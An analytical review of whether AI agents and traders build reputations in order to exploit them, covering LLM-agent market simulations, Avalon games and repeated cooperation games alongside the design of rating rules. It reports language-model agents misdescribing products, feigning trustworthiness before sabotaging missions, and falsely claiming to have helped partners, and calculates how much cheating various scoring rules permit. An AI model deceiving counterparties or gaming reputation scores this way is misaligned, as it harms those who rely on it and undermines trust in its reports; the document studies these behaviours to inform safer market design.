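The wording of Lei and colleagues' questions doesn't support their strong conclusion that the models exploit weaknesses in reputation systems without being told to, and that every seller plans to defect at the end. The question about the last round was hypothetical, and the exploitative answer was to switch to low quality in order to maximize profit, which the sellers' instructions had already made their sole objective. Every seller chose that answer, which shows that GPT-4o could identify the answer that fitted its instructions, but not that any seller was behaving well in earlier rounds so that it could cheat in the last one.

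Other questions had problems too. The one about a clean record included the claim that the seller had committed fraud, even when this was false. The one about a newly opened market went to every seller in every round, including the tenth.

The question about cutting prices comes closest to milking, because the exploitative answer mentions possibly using the high rating later. But sellers in this market couldn't set their prices, and a new shop may cut prices for fair reasons, as the new sellers on Taobao did. Even so, fewer than a quarter of the answers favored cutting prices.

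These interviews could have provided a better test. Each question came with the seller's current rating, so the records might show whether better-rated sellers were more willing to exploit their customers. But the published figures are averages over all sellers and rounds, so they don't show whether this was true.

### What the sellers did

In the runs with interviews, sellers described bad products as good about 132 times per run, or in 26% of their listings. They also re-entered the market with a fresh record about 11 times per run, or roughly once per seller. Cheating and then wiping the record would partly resemble milking, but the study doesn't report whether the sellers who re-entered had cheated beforehand or had ever had good ratings.

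Sellers cheated less in the runs that Lei and colleagues used to compare rules, misdescribing about 13% of sales (45.8 of 357 in an average run).

The timing of the bad products in these runs is more informative than the total. Sellers made about 48 in the first round, roughly a third of the total for a run, and only 10 to 13 in each later round. Some of the bad products in the first round had honest descriptions, so the early peak isn't all fraud. But the number of bad products didn't rise toward the end, as it should have if many sellers had been saving their good ratings for a final fraud.

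These figures don't rule out a smaller shift. Sellers might have made the same number of bad products in each round but misdescribed more of them near the end. The reasons they wrote for misdescribing products hint at this, since themes of deception became much more common in rounds eight to ten. That suggests some sellers were thinking about the end of the game, but it doesn't show how many cheated because of it.

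The average GPT-4o seller also earned about $12 a round, less than the $16 it could have earned by making only good products and describing them honestly. A model that misses this simple strategy may also miss milking, which is more complicated, so the lack of milking here is weak evidence that more capable models wouldn't do it.

In further runs, the researchers posted messages for the sellers about rising fees, a price war or a large loan payment due within a week. They expected this financial pressure to encourage fraud, but misdescribed sales fell to between 7 and 10 per run. Unlike the earlier sellers, these sellers could also talk to one another, so we can't tell whether the pressure or the conversation caused the drop.

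### What changed when sellers could post a bond

In another version of the market, a seller could attach a bond to a product. The bond for a product described as good was $8. A buyer who received a bad one instead could pay $1 to challenge the claim. The seller would then lose the bond, which turned a $6 profit into a $2 loss.

With bonds available, misdescribed sales fell from 45.8 to 14.0 per run, or from 13% of sales to 3%. These counts varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 21.5 and 9.4. Sellers' total profits rose by about a third, and buyers' gains nearly doubled, mostly because sellers made many more good products.

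The study's totals count against the obvious explanation that bonds made cheating unprofitable. The 14 remaining false claims earned sellers the full $6 each, or $84 in total, and cost buyers the full $4 each, so it seems that no seller lost a bond. Either the cheats left bonds off the products they misdescribed, or the buyers didn't challenge the claims.

A seller could have kept cheating as before by not posting a bond, because buyers still bought everything. The instructions included this case among their worked examples of profit, but GPT-4o still cheated less. The sellers may have expected buyers to avoid products without a bond, as careful buyers would. Or their instructions' discussion of honesty and penalties may have been enough to change their behavior. Lei and colleagues favor the view that enforcement changes how the models reason, and the sellers' written reasoning did shift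 from repairing trust toward quality and truthful marketing. But an instruction that mentions honesty could produce the same shift without any enforcement.

They also describe an earlier experiment with human buyers, from *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI* (Mehta and colleagues, 2025). Its language-model sellers advertised deceptively when ratings were the only deterrent, and bonds reduced the deception and increased honest sellers' profits. People may be choosier than the GPT-4o buyers, so this is some evidence that bonds can also work in markets where not everything sells. It isn't evidence of milking, though, because a seller can advertise deceptively without first earning buyers' trust.

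*LLM-agent interactions on markets with information asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) describes a related simulation of expert services such as car repair, where a customer may never find out whether she needed the work that a mechanic recommended. Reputation is easier to milk in such a market, because a customer who doesn't know she was cheated won't leave a bad rating. The mechanic's score could keep rising while he exploited it, as it does for an agent that makes hard demands.

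### Waiting to strike in Avalon

*Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026) provides better evidence of planning, from 188 games of the board game Avalon played by OpenAI's GPT-5.1. In the five-player version, three players are loyal and two are secretly disloyal. A leader proposes a team for each mission, and everyone votes on it. If the team is approved, its members secretly choose whether the mission should succeed or fail, and a single vote to fail makes it fail.

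The loyal side needs three successes out of five missions, and the disloyal side wins if three missions fail. The disloyal side can also win after three successes by guessing which loyal player is Merlin, who knows from the start who the disloyal players are.

A disloyal player who sabotages the first mission immediately draws suspicion, because that mission has only two members. It can instead gain the others' trust by helping the early missions succeed, then sabotage a later one. Waiting is risky, since every success brings the loyal side closer to winning. Sobel's informant faces a similar choice.

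GPT-5.1 has a setting for how much it reasons before it answers, and Ellawela compared three levels with six games at each. At the low level (an average of 7.5 seconds of reasoning per decision), disloyal players never let an early mission succeed in order to sabotage a later one. They used this strategy in five of the six games at the medium level (37.5 seconds) and four at the high level (107 seconds).

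The contrast is probably smaller than those figures suggest, because low-effort players used the same strategy in 27 of 76 five-player games elsewhere in the study. (The 76 may include the six games above, since the other sets contain only 70 five-player games.) If the true rate is about 36% regardless of effort, six games without the strategy would happen about 7% of the time, and nine or more cases in the 12 games at medium and high effort would happen less than 1% of the time. So more reasoning probably makes the strategy more common. But players carried memories from one game to the next, so the games weren't independent and the real uncertainty is larger.

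This is the most direct sign in any of these experiments that a language model can give up an immediate gain to be trusted later. In one game at medium effort, a disloyal player helped two missions succeed before it sabotaged one. However, disloyal players had instructions to sabotage missions and deceive the loyal side, with a reminder to appear trustworthy while doing so. The result shows that GPT-5.1 can carry out a patient betrayal when its role calls for one, but not that it would choose one while running a shop. Ellawela also doesn't report whether the players who waited won more often.

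Avalon also has something close to partner choice, because leaders choose who is on each team. In one series, the same five agents played 50 games and took notes on one another after each game, once everyone's role was known. After 20 games, Ellawela ranked the agents by how many favorable words the others had used about them. Over the remaining games, the top two served on approved teams 46% more often than the bottom two. The difference was still 38% after excluding leaders' picks of themselves.

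A well-regarded agent therefore had more chances to do damage when it drew a disloyal role. Some agents noted this risk. In the 35th game, one wrote that relying on past games "can be a trap" if a trusted player had drawn a disloyal role this time.

But nothing suggests that the agents had earned their good reputations in order to exploit them. The game assigned roles at random, and loyal players on a mission had no option to sabotage it. An agent could not choose to be loyal for ten games and disloyal in the eleventh, so it could not plan to milk its reputation across games the way a seller could.

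### When the models know which round is last

Theory predicts that in a game with a known end, an opportunist may behave well for a long time and then cheat near the end. The experiments with language models show a less orderly pattern.

Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, put three agents in a group and told them the game would last ten rounds. In each round, an agent could keep 10 points or add them to a common pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9 and divided it equally among the agents. An agent that contributed 10 points got back between 3.7 and 9.7 of them, depending on the multiplier, so it always earned more in that round by keeping them. But the group earned the most in total when everyone contributed.

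The groups consisted of GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku or Mistral Large. Agents contributed in roughly 40% to 60% of cases at first, but contributions declined over the game and had collapsed by the final rounds. Because the decline began early, it looks more like a gradual loss of trust than a planned betrayal at the end. The study didn't include a game with an unknown end, so we can't tell how much of the decline came from agents knowing which round was last.

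Huynh and colleagues also gave the agents cooperative or selfish personalities. Agents with selfish instructions contributed at most about 2% of the time, so some of the defection in the averages came from the researchers' instructions. In the study's two-player, ten-round games, Claude 3.5 Haiku instead tended to cooperate more as the game went on.

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, looked more closely at when cooperation breaks down. They told five small open-weight models that each Prisoner's Dilemma would last exactly ten rounds. People in such games often cooperate until near the end and then defect, and they switch earlier as they gain experience. The models often didn't follow this pattern. Some went back and forth between cooperating and defecting, and others defected early for no clear reason.

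The written reasoning of one model, Qwen3-8B, helps explain this. Under the game's scoring, a player who thinks its partner will cooperate with probability p expects 3p points from cooperating and 4p + 1 from defecting. Defecting is better for any p, and the model chose it on that basis. This calculation is correct for a single round but leaves out how the partner will react in the next one, so the model was reasoning like an agent with a β of zero.

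Jung and colleagues then added one sentence to the instructions, a reminder that the best move in a single round might not give the highest total. They tested the effect in 30-round games against programmed opponents, some generous and some exploitative. Without the reminder, Qwen3-8B cooperated with the generous opponents 53 percentage points more often than with the exploitative ones. The reminder raised the difference to 80 points. It had little effect on Llama-3.1-8B, which has no special training in reasoning.

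A sentence in its instructions can apparently change the weight a language model gives to the future, whereas a reinforcement learner's β stays where its programmer set it. This makes the language model's conduct harder to predict. A reminder to think ahead could lead a seller to protect its reputation or to save it for a larger fraud.

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is the third study with a known end. In each round of its main game, one agent could give up a small amount to give a second agent a larger benefit. Agents never met the same partner twice, so they couldn't return a favor directly. In some versions, the second agent could post a public message about its partner's behavior, in one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism.

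When the number of rounds was fixed and known, models trained to reason at length mostly refused to help anyone, even if their partners could post messages. They never built a good reputation that they could later exploit. Likewise, the chain store doesn't build a reputation when its rivals have no doubts about its character. Some of the chat models, which answer without long reasoning, helped at high rates even though helping didn't serve their interests.

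### When a good record is worth having

Zhu and colleagues got very different results when the game had no set end. The table shows how often each model helped its partner.

| Model | Without public messages | With public messages |
|---|---|---|
| *Reasoning models* | | |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% |
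| *Chat models* | | |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

The reasoning models helped only when others would hear about it and the game would continue. The reason in their written reflections was that helping would earn them a good reputation, which would lead other agents to help them later. The models also tended to help less when the researchers told them to value future rewards less. They behaved well for a later gain, which is the first half of milking, but the gain described in their reflections was fair treatment from future partners, which harms nobody.

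The experiment couldn't show whether the agents would have gone on to exploit their reputations. The scores that Zhu and colleagues report imply that each agent had only four chances to help or refuse, which is hardly enough to build a reputation, exploit it and see what happens. The pairings were also random, so a good reputation could lead partners to treat an agent more kindly but couldn't bring it more partners.

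In a further test, agents could report on their own conduct and lie about it. Strong reasoning models mostly helped and reported honestly. Some weaker ones refused to help but claimed to have helped, which reduced their own earnings in the long run. They were trying to get a good reputation without earning it, whereas an agent that milks its reputation first earns it through good conduct.

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in four games where selfish play hurts everyone. They told each model to maximize its own points and scored the results from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates). The models scored 0.07 when they had no chance to build trust and 0.59 when they played repeatedly with the same partner.

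Reputation worked less well. In these versions, each model met a new partner every round and saw what that partner had done over the last three rounds. The average score was 0.32. When the models could also see how their partner's earlier partners had behaved, the average fell to 0.23, although in theory the extra information lets them tell a selfish defection from a deserved punishment.

The models' responses to these records gave them little reason to build a good one. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner who had defected in the previous round, but they also cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record. Cooperating was therefore a poor way here for an agent to gain trust that it could later exploit.

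Most of the models didn't start by building trust either. In two of the four games, every model except the Gemini ones made the selfish choice in 50% to 100% of first rounds. A strategy of building trust and then betraying it should start with cooperation.

Tewolde and colleagues also varied the length of the visible record in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Reputation worked better with shorter records, possibly because the models handle long histories poorly. It also worked better when the game was less likely to continue. Theory predicts the opposite, because a good reputation is less useful to an agent that expects fewer future rounds. Both results suggest that the models weren't valuing their records according to how useful they would be later.

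The design left little room for milking. In the main experiment, the chance of another round was 80%, so a game lasted five rounds on average. Partners were assigned at random, so an agent with a perfect record got no more of them than one with a terrible record.

Jung and colleagues tested more directly whether a model behaves differently when its reputation is at stake. In each single-round game, the model saw its partner's public score, between −5 and +5. Reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more often with high-scoring partners than with low-scoring ones. They also cooperated about 12 points more often when their own choice would go on record than when it was anonymous, compared with a difference of only about 4 points for the other models.

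In the anonymous games, reasoning models unexpectedly sometimes defected more often against partners with a perfect score of +5 than against those with +4. Jung and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to exploit highly trustworthy partners when doing so can't affect one's own reputation. The effect was small and, as in the wave of exploitation among Q-learners, it concerns the victim's good record, not the exploiter's. To detect a model milking its own reputation, an experiment would have to vary the model's own score and let it keep playing afterward, but these games ended after one move.

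## How much should recent conduct count?

A marketplace can choose how its score treats old conduct, though not how patient its traders are. A cumulative score averages everything an agent has done. A window counts only the last few dealings. Recency weighting, which the running example uses, gives each act less weight as it ages. The choice strongly affects how long an agent can cheat before its customers leave, and has a smaller effect on how often it can cheat over many years.

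### How long a run of cheating can last

Suppose customers deal only with agents whose score is at least 0.9, and an agent with a perfect score starts exploiting them every round.

| Scoring rule | Exploitations in a row that leave the score at 0.9 or above |
|---|---|
| Cumulative, after 90 honest rounds | 10 |
| Cumulative, after 900 honest rounds | 100 |
| Window of 20 rounds | 2 |
| Recency weight of 0.05 | 2 |
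| Recency weight of 0.10 | 1 |

An agent that is about to leave the market can exploit one more customer in each case, because customers see its score before it acts. After 900 honest rounds and 100 exploitations, the next customer still sees a score of 0.9.

Under a cumulative score, nine honest rounds offset one exploitation, no matter how long ago they happened. The longer the record, the less each new act affects the score. If business is proportional to the score, β is 0.95 and the gain from exploiting, g, is 0.5, then exploiting once from a perfect record reduces the agent's later profit by about 0.18 after 90 honest rounds and 0.02 after 900. Exploiting becomes profitable after only 24 honest rounds.

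The same slowness hurts an agent that reforms. After the run of 100 exploitations, it would need 1,000 more honest rounds to raise its score from 0.9 to 0.95.

A window of 20 and a λ of 0.05 both give the latest act a weight of 5%. Under either rule, the lost score from one exploitation eventually adds up to one full round of business. Under the window, the whole loss falls within 20 rounds, whereas recency weighting spreads some of it over much later rounds, which an impatient agent hardly cares about. With β at 0.95, the loss is worth 0.61 under the window and 0.49 under recency weighting. The window therefore deters this agent from exploiting, but a λ of 0.05 does not, because it is just below the minimum worked out earlier.

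On the other hand, the window lets an agent repeat a double exploitation sooner. The agent needs 18 honest rounds in between, compared with 70 under recency weighting at λ = 0.05, because a recency-weighted score climbs slowly near the top.

### How often an agent can cheat in the long run

All three rules let an agent cheat repeatedly. Under each one, it can exploit up to one round in ten in the long run without its score falling below 0.9.

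This is obvious for a cumulative score, which is simply the share of honest rounds. It is nearly as obvious for a window of 20, which allows two exploitations in any 20 rounds. For recency weighting, we can add up the changes in the score. An honest round changes it by λ(1 − s) and an exploitation changes it by −λs. Over T rounds, the total change is therefore

λ × (number of honest rounds − sum of the scores)

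The scores are all at least 0.9, so their sum is at least 0.9T. The score can't fall by more than 0.1 in total, from 1 to 0.9. Putting these together,

number of exploitations ≤ T/10 + 0.1/λ

The second term is a one-time allowance of two exploitations at λ = 0.05 and one at λ = 0.10. Over thousands of rounds it hardly matters, and exploitation is limited to one round in ten. A cumulative score has a similar allowance, but it equals a tenth of the agent's accumulated honest rounds, so it can grow indefinitely.

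An agent can reach the full 10% under a cumulative score or a window by exploiting every tenth round. Under recency weighting it falls somewhat short, because its score fluctuates and even the lowest point can't fall below the cut-off. At λ = 0.02 it can exploit about one round in eleven, and at λ = 0.05 about one in fourteen. At λ = 0.10 it can exploit only once, from a score of exactly 1, because its score never quite returns to 1 afterward and any later exploitation would take it below 0.9.

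A designer could therefore set λ at or above the distance between the cut-off and a perfect score, but this would also penalize honest agents. If 2% of an honest agent's deals go wrong by accident, its score is below 0.9 about 4% of the time at λ = 0.10. With a window of 20, its score is below 0.9 only 0.7% of the time, because that takes three accidents within 20 deals.

Whether an agent gains by cheating in one round out of ten depends on how customers use its score. If business is proportional to the score, the agent averages 0.945 a round under a window of 20, less than the 1 it would earn by staying honest. But if customers treat every agent above the cut-off alike, it averages 1.05. A marketplace creates this second situation when it reduces its scores to a "trusted seller" badge.

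The limit also counts rounds, not money. An agent that deals honestly in nine small sales and cheats in one large one stays within it, as Kerr and Cohen's sellers did by cheating only on large sales.

### Counting with a forgetting factor

Many trust systems store counts of good and bad dealings instead of a single score. In the beta reputation system, which Jøsang and Ismail proposed in 2002, an agent with r good dealings and b bad ones has a score of

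(r + 1) / (r + b + 2)

The added numbers give a newcomer a score of one half. The system multiplies both counts by a forgetting factor between 0 and 1 before adding each new dealing, so older conduct counts for less.

With a factor of 0.95, the two counts together level off at 20, so this version resembles a λ of 0.05. The main difference is that the score always stays a little closer to one half. An agent that has been honest for a very long time scores 21/22, or about 0.955. One exploitation lowers this to 0.909 and a second lowers it to 0.866, so the agent can exploit once without losing customers, but not twice in a row. In the long run it can exploit in at most 6% of rounds, down from 10%, because a score of 0.9 now requires a weighted share of 94% honest dealings. A designer could get the same limit from the running example's score by raising the cut-off to 0.94.

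The counts also make a newcomer's score move faster than an established agent's. Ten honest dealings raise it from 0.5 to 0.9. This helps honest newcomers, but also cheats who can open new accounts.

TrustGuard, a 2005 design by Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu for peer-to-peer networks, deals with oscillating conduct more directly. It scores an agent by adding terms for its current conduct, its average past conduct and how fast its conduct is changing. The third term lowers the score as soon as a reliable agent starts behaving badly, when the long-run average has barely moved.

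This shortens a run of cheating, but it doesn't change the long-run limit if rises and falls have equal weight. Conduct can't keep falling forever, so rises and falls cancel out over time. If the first two weights add up to one, the average score again equals the share of honest conduct, so an agent that stays above 0.9 can still cheat in up to 10% of rounds. Only giving falls more weight than rises would lower that limit.

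### Customers who learn from averages

The customers so far have followed a published score. Many trading programs instead learn from their own results which option pays best. A common method is to keep a running total of what each option has earned, or would have earned, and almost always choose the option with the highest total. These totals act as a cumulative score, so a patient opponent can exploit the program in much the same way.

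*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) gives an example, restated here in dollars. A seller offers one item in each of 1,200 rounds. The item is worth $1 to the buyer in half the rounds, $2 in a quarter and $4 in the remaining quarter. Before she learns the price, the buyer must decide whether to make an open offer of up to $4. She keeps a separate total for each of the three values.

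The best fixed price earns the seller about $1,200. Suppose he instead gives the item away for the first 600 rounds and then charges $4.

- When the item is worth $4, the buyer never loses, so she buys to the end.
- When it is worth $2, she gains $2 each time in the first half and loses $2 each time in the second. Her total reaches zero only at the end, so she keeps buying.
- When it is worth $1, she loses $3 each time in the second half, so her total reaches zero around round 800 and she stops.

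The seller earns about $1,600, a third more than with the fixed price. With more carefully timed offers, he can take almost all of the $2,400 the items are worth to her.

After a long run of free items, a buyer might take a few high prices for an anomaly and keep paying $4 for something worth $2. Braverman and colleagues point out that we know she should stop only because we know what the seller is going to do.

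Even a buyer who never offers more than the item is worth to her can lose some money this way. In the same example, the seller can earn $1,400 by selling only at $2 for the first third of the game and then accepting $1 as well. When the item is worth $4, the buyer keeps paying $2 to the end, because offering $2 built up a lead before the seller began accepting $1.

The usual guarantee for learning programs, called no regret, is that over a long game the program does about as well as if it had chosen the best single option every time. The buyer who overpays meets this guarantee. When the item is worth $2, she ends with a total of zero, the same as if she had never bought.

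*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) extends the analysis from auctions to other games. Its example needs only two actions for the exploiter, which we can call good and bad conduct, and three for the learner, which we can call trusting, opposing and ignoring him. The payoffs are roughly as follows.

| Exploiter's conduct | Learner trusts | Learner opposes | Learner ignores |
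|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Exploiter 0, learner 0.01 | Exploiter −2, learner −1 | Exploiter −2, learner 0 |
| Bad | Exploiter 0, learner −1 | Exploiter −2, learner 1 | Exploiter 2, learner 0 |

If the exploiter had to commit publicly in advance to a fixed mixture of good and bad conduct, he could earn at most 0. The most a player can earn through such a commitment is called the Stackelberg value.

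The exploiter can do much better against a learner that follows running totals. He behaves well for 500 rounds, during which the learner trusts him. The learner's totals are then 5 for trusting, −500 for opposing and 0 for ignoring. When he turns bad, the total for trusting falls to 0 after five rounds, and the learner starts to ignore him. It should oppose him, but the total for opposing takes until the end of the game to rise from −500 to 0. The exploiter earns 2 in nearly every round after he turns bad, or about 990 in all.

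A learner can prevent this by keeping a separate set of totals for each choice, covering only the rounds in which it made that choice. Hartline (2026) explains in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that this works here because the learner starts a new set of totals when it starts ignoring the exploiter, and opposing him is ahead in that set from the first round.

A program of this kind has no swap regret, which means it couldn't have done much better by replacing one choice with another every time it made that choice. Deng and colleagues prove that an exploiter facing such a learner can't earn more than the Stackelberg value per round in the long run. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) shows that his best long-run reply is to play the same Stackelberg strategy in every round, so he gains nothing by first building trust. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian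 Games* (2022) shows that for any learner without this property, there is some game in which an exploiter can earn more than the Stackelberg value.

Deng and colleagues also prove that when the learner has only two options, ordinary no-regret learning gives the same protection. This covers the simplest kind of trust, where a customer either deals with an agent or doesn't.

Suppose a customer gains 1 from an honest deal and loses 9 when the agent cheats her, so she should deal if she expects honesty at least 90% of the time. An agent that commits to a strategy in advance could earn at most 1.05 a round, by cheating in one round out of ten. An agent that is honest for 900 rounds and then cheats for 100 also averages 1.05.

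So when customers have two options, building up a good record doesn't increase the agent's average earnings over a very long game. It does let the agent choose when to cheat, which matters if the agent intends to leave. The timing also matters if the customers are different people, since the last hundred bear the whole loss.

The stronger guarantee may take a long time to have any effect. Hartline gives an example in which the learner earns only slightly more from the option that protects it than from the one the exploiter prefers. If the difference is one cent, a learner that still loses an average of one cent a round through its choices could be giving the exploiter $1 a round instead of nothing. Most real dealings with a seller involve both private information and several stages, and Hartline adds that learners need even stronger guarantees in games with either.

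### Customers who reason about the record

Customers may also use a seller's record to predict what the seller is likely to do next. *Optimal Windows for Aggregating Ratings in Electronic Marketplaces* (Aperjis and Johari, 2010) studies scores that average a seller's ratings over a fixed window. It finds that longer windows tend to make patient sellers more truthful and higher-quality sellers less truthful. A bad rating stays in a longer window for more rounds, which matters more to a patient seller. But the rating is also a smaller share of the record, so a seller with otherwise excellent ratings can absorb it more easily.

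In *Efficiency and Robustness of Binary Feedback Mechanisms in Trading Environments*, Dellarocas (2003) concludes that a site may need to show only the latest rating. In the model, a seller auctions one item per round and decides after payment whether to make an effort. Buyers rate each item good or bad, and the site shows how many of roughly the last N ratings were bad.

Suppose effort costs the seller $10 and reduces the chance of a bad item from 100% to 10%. A good item is worth $30 to the bidder who sets the price, a bad one is worth nothing, and the seller's discount factor is 0.95. If everyone knew she would always make the effort, she would earn $17 a round. In the best equilibrium, a seller who starts with a clean record earns the equivalent of $15.89 a round, whether the site shows one rating or twenty. Publishing her complete history can't raise this figure. She loses the other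 $1.11 because buyers have to bid less after a bad rating, even when the bad item was an accident.

The number of ratings the site shows, N, affects only the size of the reaction. If the site shows one rating, she makes the effort with a probability of 57% after a bad rating. If it shows twenty, each bad rating lowers the probability by about 4 percentage points.

She always makes the effort when her record is clean, so she isn't milking her reputation. Cheating saves her $10 whatever her record is, whereas in the running example an agent with a better score has more business to cheat on. Dellarocas's result is therefore weak support for using very short records in markets where good ratings bring many more orders.

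One disadvantage of longer windows in the model is that they work only if buyers value good items more highly relative to the cost of effort. With the numbers above, a good item has to be worth more than $13 if the site shows one rating, and more than $25 if it shows twenty.

The second disadvantage appears when sellers can easily change their names. To stop them from shedding a bad record, the site has to give every newcomer the worst possible record. If the site shows only the latest rating, this costs a new seller about $12 out of lifetime earnings worth $318. If it shows twenty ratings, the cost rises to $234.

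Dellarocas also considers buyers who leave no rating, and finds that the site should count a missing rating as a good one, as Taobao did. eBay ignored missing ratings at the time.

In Pei (2022), *Reputation Effects under Short Memories*, regular cheating can be stable when customers see a long record of past sales. They see how many times a seller cheated in the last K sales, but not when. Suppose K is 20 and customers trust her if they think she is at least 90% likely to treat them honestly. An opportunist cheats once every 20 sales, just as her previous betrayal drops out of the record, so the record always shows exactly one. Customers know from this that she is an opportunist, but they can't tell where she is in the cycle. They therefore see only a 5% chance that she will cheat them today, and they keep trusting her.

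With a K of 5, the same pattern would mean a 20% chance of being cheated, and customers would refuse to deal. A longer window lets more customers see each betrayal but gives each of them less reason to act on it. Pei also notes that the seller can cheat several times per window if the share is low enough for customers to tolerate. In this example, the seller could cheat on 2 sales in 20, the same 10% as with customers who just follow a score.

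Pei proves that customers get nearly the best possible outcome in every equilibrium only if the window is shorter than some limit. A patient seller can earn at least as much as a committed seller would, however short the window is.

In this model, a seller never finds it worthwhile to betray customers from a clean record and later restore it. This appears to contradict Liu and Skrzypacz, whose sellers do so repeatedly. The results differ partly because Liu and Skrzypacz's customers see the order of a seller's recent acts, and partly because cheating in their model is more tempting when customers are more trusting. Pei assumes the opposite. For example, a seller might find it easier to provide good service to a customer who bought the expensive version, because it breaks down less often. The running example is closer to Liu and Skrzypacz in this respect, so a short window may not end the cycle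 in that example.

### The rating that best motivates effort

In *Motivational Ratings*, Hörner and Lambert (2021) ask which rating would make a worker try hardest if she works partly to persuade the market that she is able. They prove that the best rating is a weighted sum of past observations, like all the scores at the start of this section. This rating is the sum of two processes, each of which carries its own value forward from one moment to the next, so a single recency-weighted average isn't enough. In an earlier version of the paper, they describe one process as reflecting the rater's belief about the worker and the other as reflecting the worker's preferences.

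A designer could approximate this by keeping two scores that change at different speeds and publishing a combination of them. The best combination can be counterintuitive, since Hörner and Lambert find that working harder now may lower some of a worker's future ratings.

Their result shows that a designer can generally do better than a single λ, but it doesn't show which ratings would stop a cheat, because the worker in their model chooses how hard to try, not when to betray a customer who relies on her. If customers used such a rating with a cut-off of 0.9, and its weights added up to one, the long-run limit would again be 10%.

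### Scores for AI agents

Designs for markets of AI agents use the same few methods. *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that scores language-model agents on how often they complete tasks, how punctual they are, what resources they contribute and whether their records are consistent. The system updates its estimates by Bayes' rule and gives older evidence less weight. The paper doesn't specify how fast the weight should fall, although that rate largely determines how many times in a row an agent could cheat.

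A separate module that forecasts malicious behavior detected six kinds of attack better than two existing methods did, by about 15% and 17% on average. The attacks included hidden instructions, impersonation and collusion, but not agents that build up a good score to exploit it. The system also recorded batches of agents' actions in under a third of a second in 99% of cases. Neither test shows how well the reputation score would work against an agent that knew the formula and adapted to it.

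The experiments described earlier don't fill this gap. Ren and colleagues used a recency-weighted score and Tewolde and colleagues varied the length of the record, but a good record couldn't bring an agent more partners in either study.

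## Should bad conduct be remembered longer than good?

A score that rises and falls at the same speed lets an agent cheat in up to one round in ten and still keep a score of 0.9. Designers can lower that limit with an asymmetric update, which makes a score fall faster after bad conduct than it rises after good conduct. This makes repeated cheating rarer, but it also hurts honest agents who have accidents. Economists have reached seemingly opposite conclusions about how long markets should keep failures on record.

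### The gain and the price

In the running example with λ = 0.05, exploiting cuts an agent's score by 5%, and an honest round closes 5% of the gap between the score and 1. An agent at 0.9 must first climb to about 0.947 to exploit again without falling below 0.9, and this takes 13 honest rounds. If an honest round closes only 1% of the gap, the climb takes 64 rounds.

Slower recovery also increases the later profit an agent loses each time it exploits. If business is proportional to the score and β is 0.95, an agent that exploits once from a perfect score loses about 0.80 in later profit, up from 0.49. Exploiting gains it 0.5, so it now earns more by staying honest.

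Now consider an honest agent whose deals go wrong by accident 2% of the time. Its score settles around the level where the average rise from honest rounds equals the average fall from accidents. Under the slower rule, this is where

0.98 × 0.01 × (1 − s) = 0.02 × 0.05 × s

which gives a score of about 0.91, compared with 0.98 under the first rule. If customers require a score of 0.9, the agent is below the cut-off less than 1% of the time under the first rule and about 40% of the time under the second.

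The honest agent does so badly because at a score of 0.9, one failure undoes the work of 45 honest rounds. An agent can therefore stay near 0.9 only if it fails in at most about one round in 46, or 2.2%. Accidents lower the score as much as fraud does, so an honest agent with a 2% accident rate barely stays within that limit. A designer could set the same long-run limit by keeping the two speeds equal and using a stricter cut-off of 0.978.

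### A market that never forgets

Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo (2021), in *Memory and Markets*, argue that negative records should last much longer than positive ones. In their main model, sellers don't cheat, but their quality switches at random between good and bad, for example when a business gets a new manager. Buyers learn a seller's quality only by buying from her, and then leave a rating for later buyers.

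Suppose an item costs $10 to supply. It is worth $20 to a buyer if the seller is good and nothing if she is bad. Each seller has one item to sell per year on average. About once every five years, she is randomly reassigned as good or bad, with a 40% chance of being good. An item from a random seller is worth $8 on average, less than it costs to supply, so buyers will deal only with sellers who seem better than average.

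If buyers can see every past rating, trade eventually stops, even if they know at the start exactly which sellers are good. Every good seller turns bad sooner or later and gets a bad rating. The chance that she is good again then climbs back toward 40% but never exceeds it, and buyers need at least 50% to buy. No one buys from her again, so she cannot show that she has improved.

Deleting old bad ratings solves this problem by putting these sellers back among those with no visible record. The table applies Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's formula for the total gain to buyers and sellers, assuming the site doesn't keep positive ratings.

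| How long a bad rating stays visible | Yearly gain from trade per seller |
|---|---|
| 1 year | $0.83 |
| 2 years | $1.61 |
| 4.8 years (the best length) | $2.02 |
| 10 years | $1.75 |
| 20 years | $1.18 |
| Forever | $0 |

If bad ratings disappeared after less than about six months, the pool would contain so many bad sellers that nobody would buy from it.

After 4.8 years, a seller with a bad rating has only a 25% chance of being good, so her item is worth about $5 on average and costs $10 to supply. Giving her another chance still makes sense, because if she is good she can make many profitable sales before she changes again. But an individual buyer has no reason to pay for an experiment that mostly benefits later buyers. If the old rating is deleted, he can't tell her from the other sellers in the pool, about 73% of whom are good, so he willingly pays about $14.60.

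Positive ratings have the opposite effect on the pool. While a good rating is visible, buyers can tell that seller from the sellers with no record, which lowers the average quality of those left in the pool. In this example, a site that hides bad ratings after 4.8 years can show good ones for at most 15 months. If it showed them for longer, buyers would refuse to deal with anyone who has no record. A good rating also tends to renew itself, because it brings new sales, which bring new good ratings, whereas a bad rating only stops a seller from trading for a fixed time.

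Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo suggest that eBay should have considered this in 2008, when it based its main reputation indicator on the last year of feedback, with the same limit for good and bad ratings. They also think that credit bureaus in high-risk markets may do harm by collecting more positive information, because this makes borrowing harder for people without a record.

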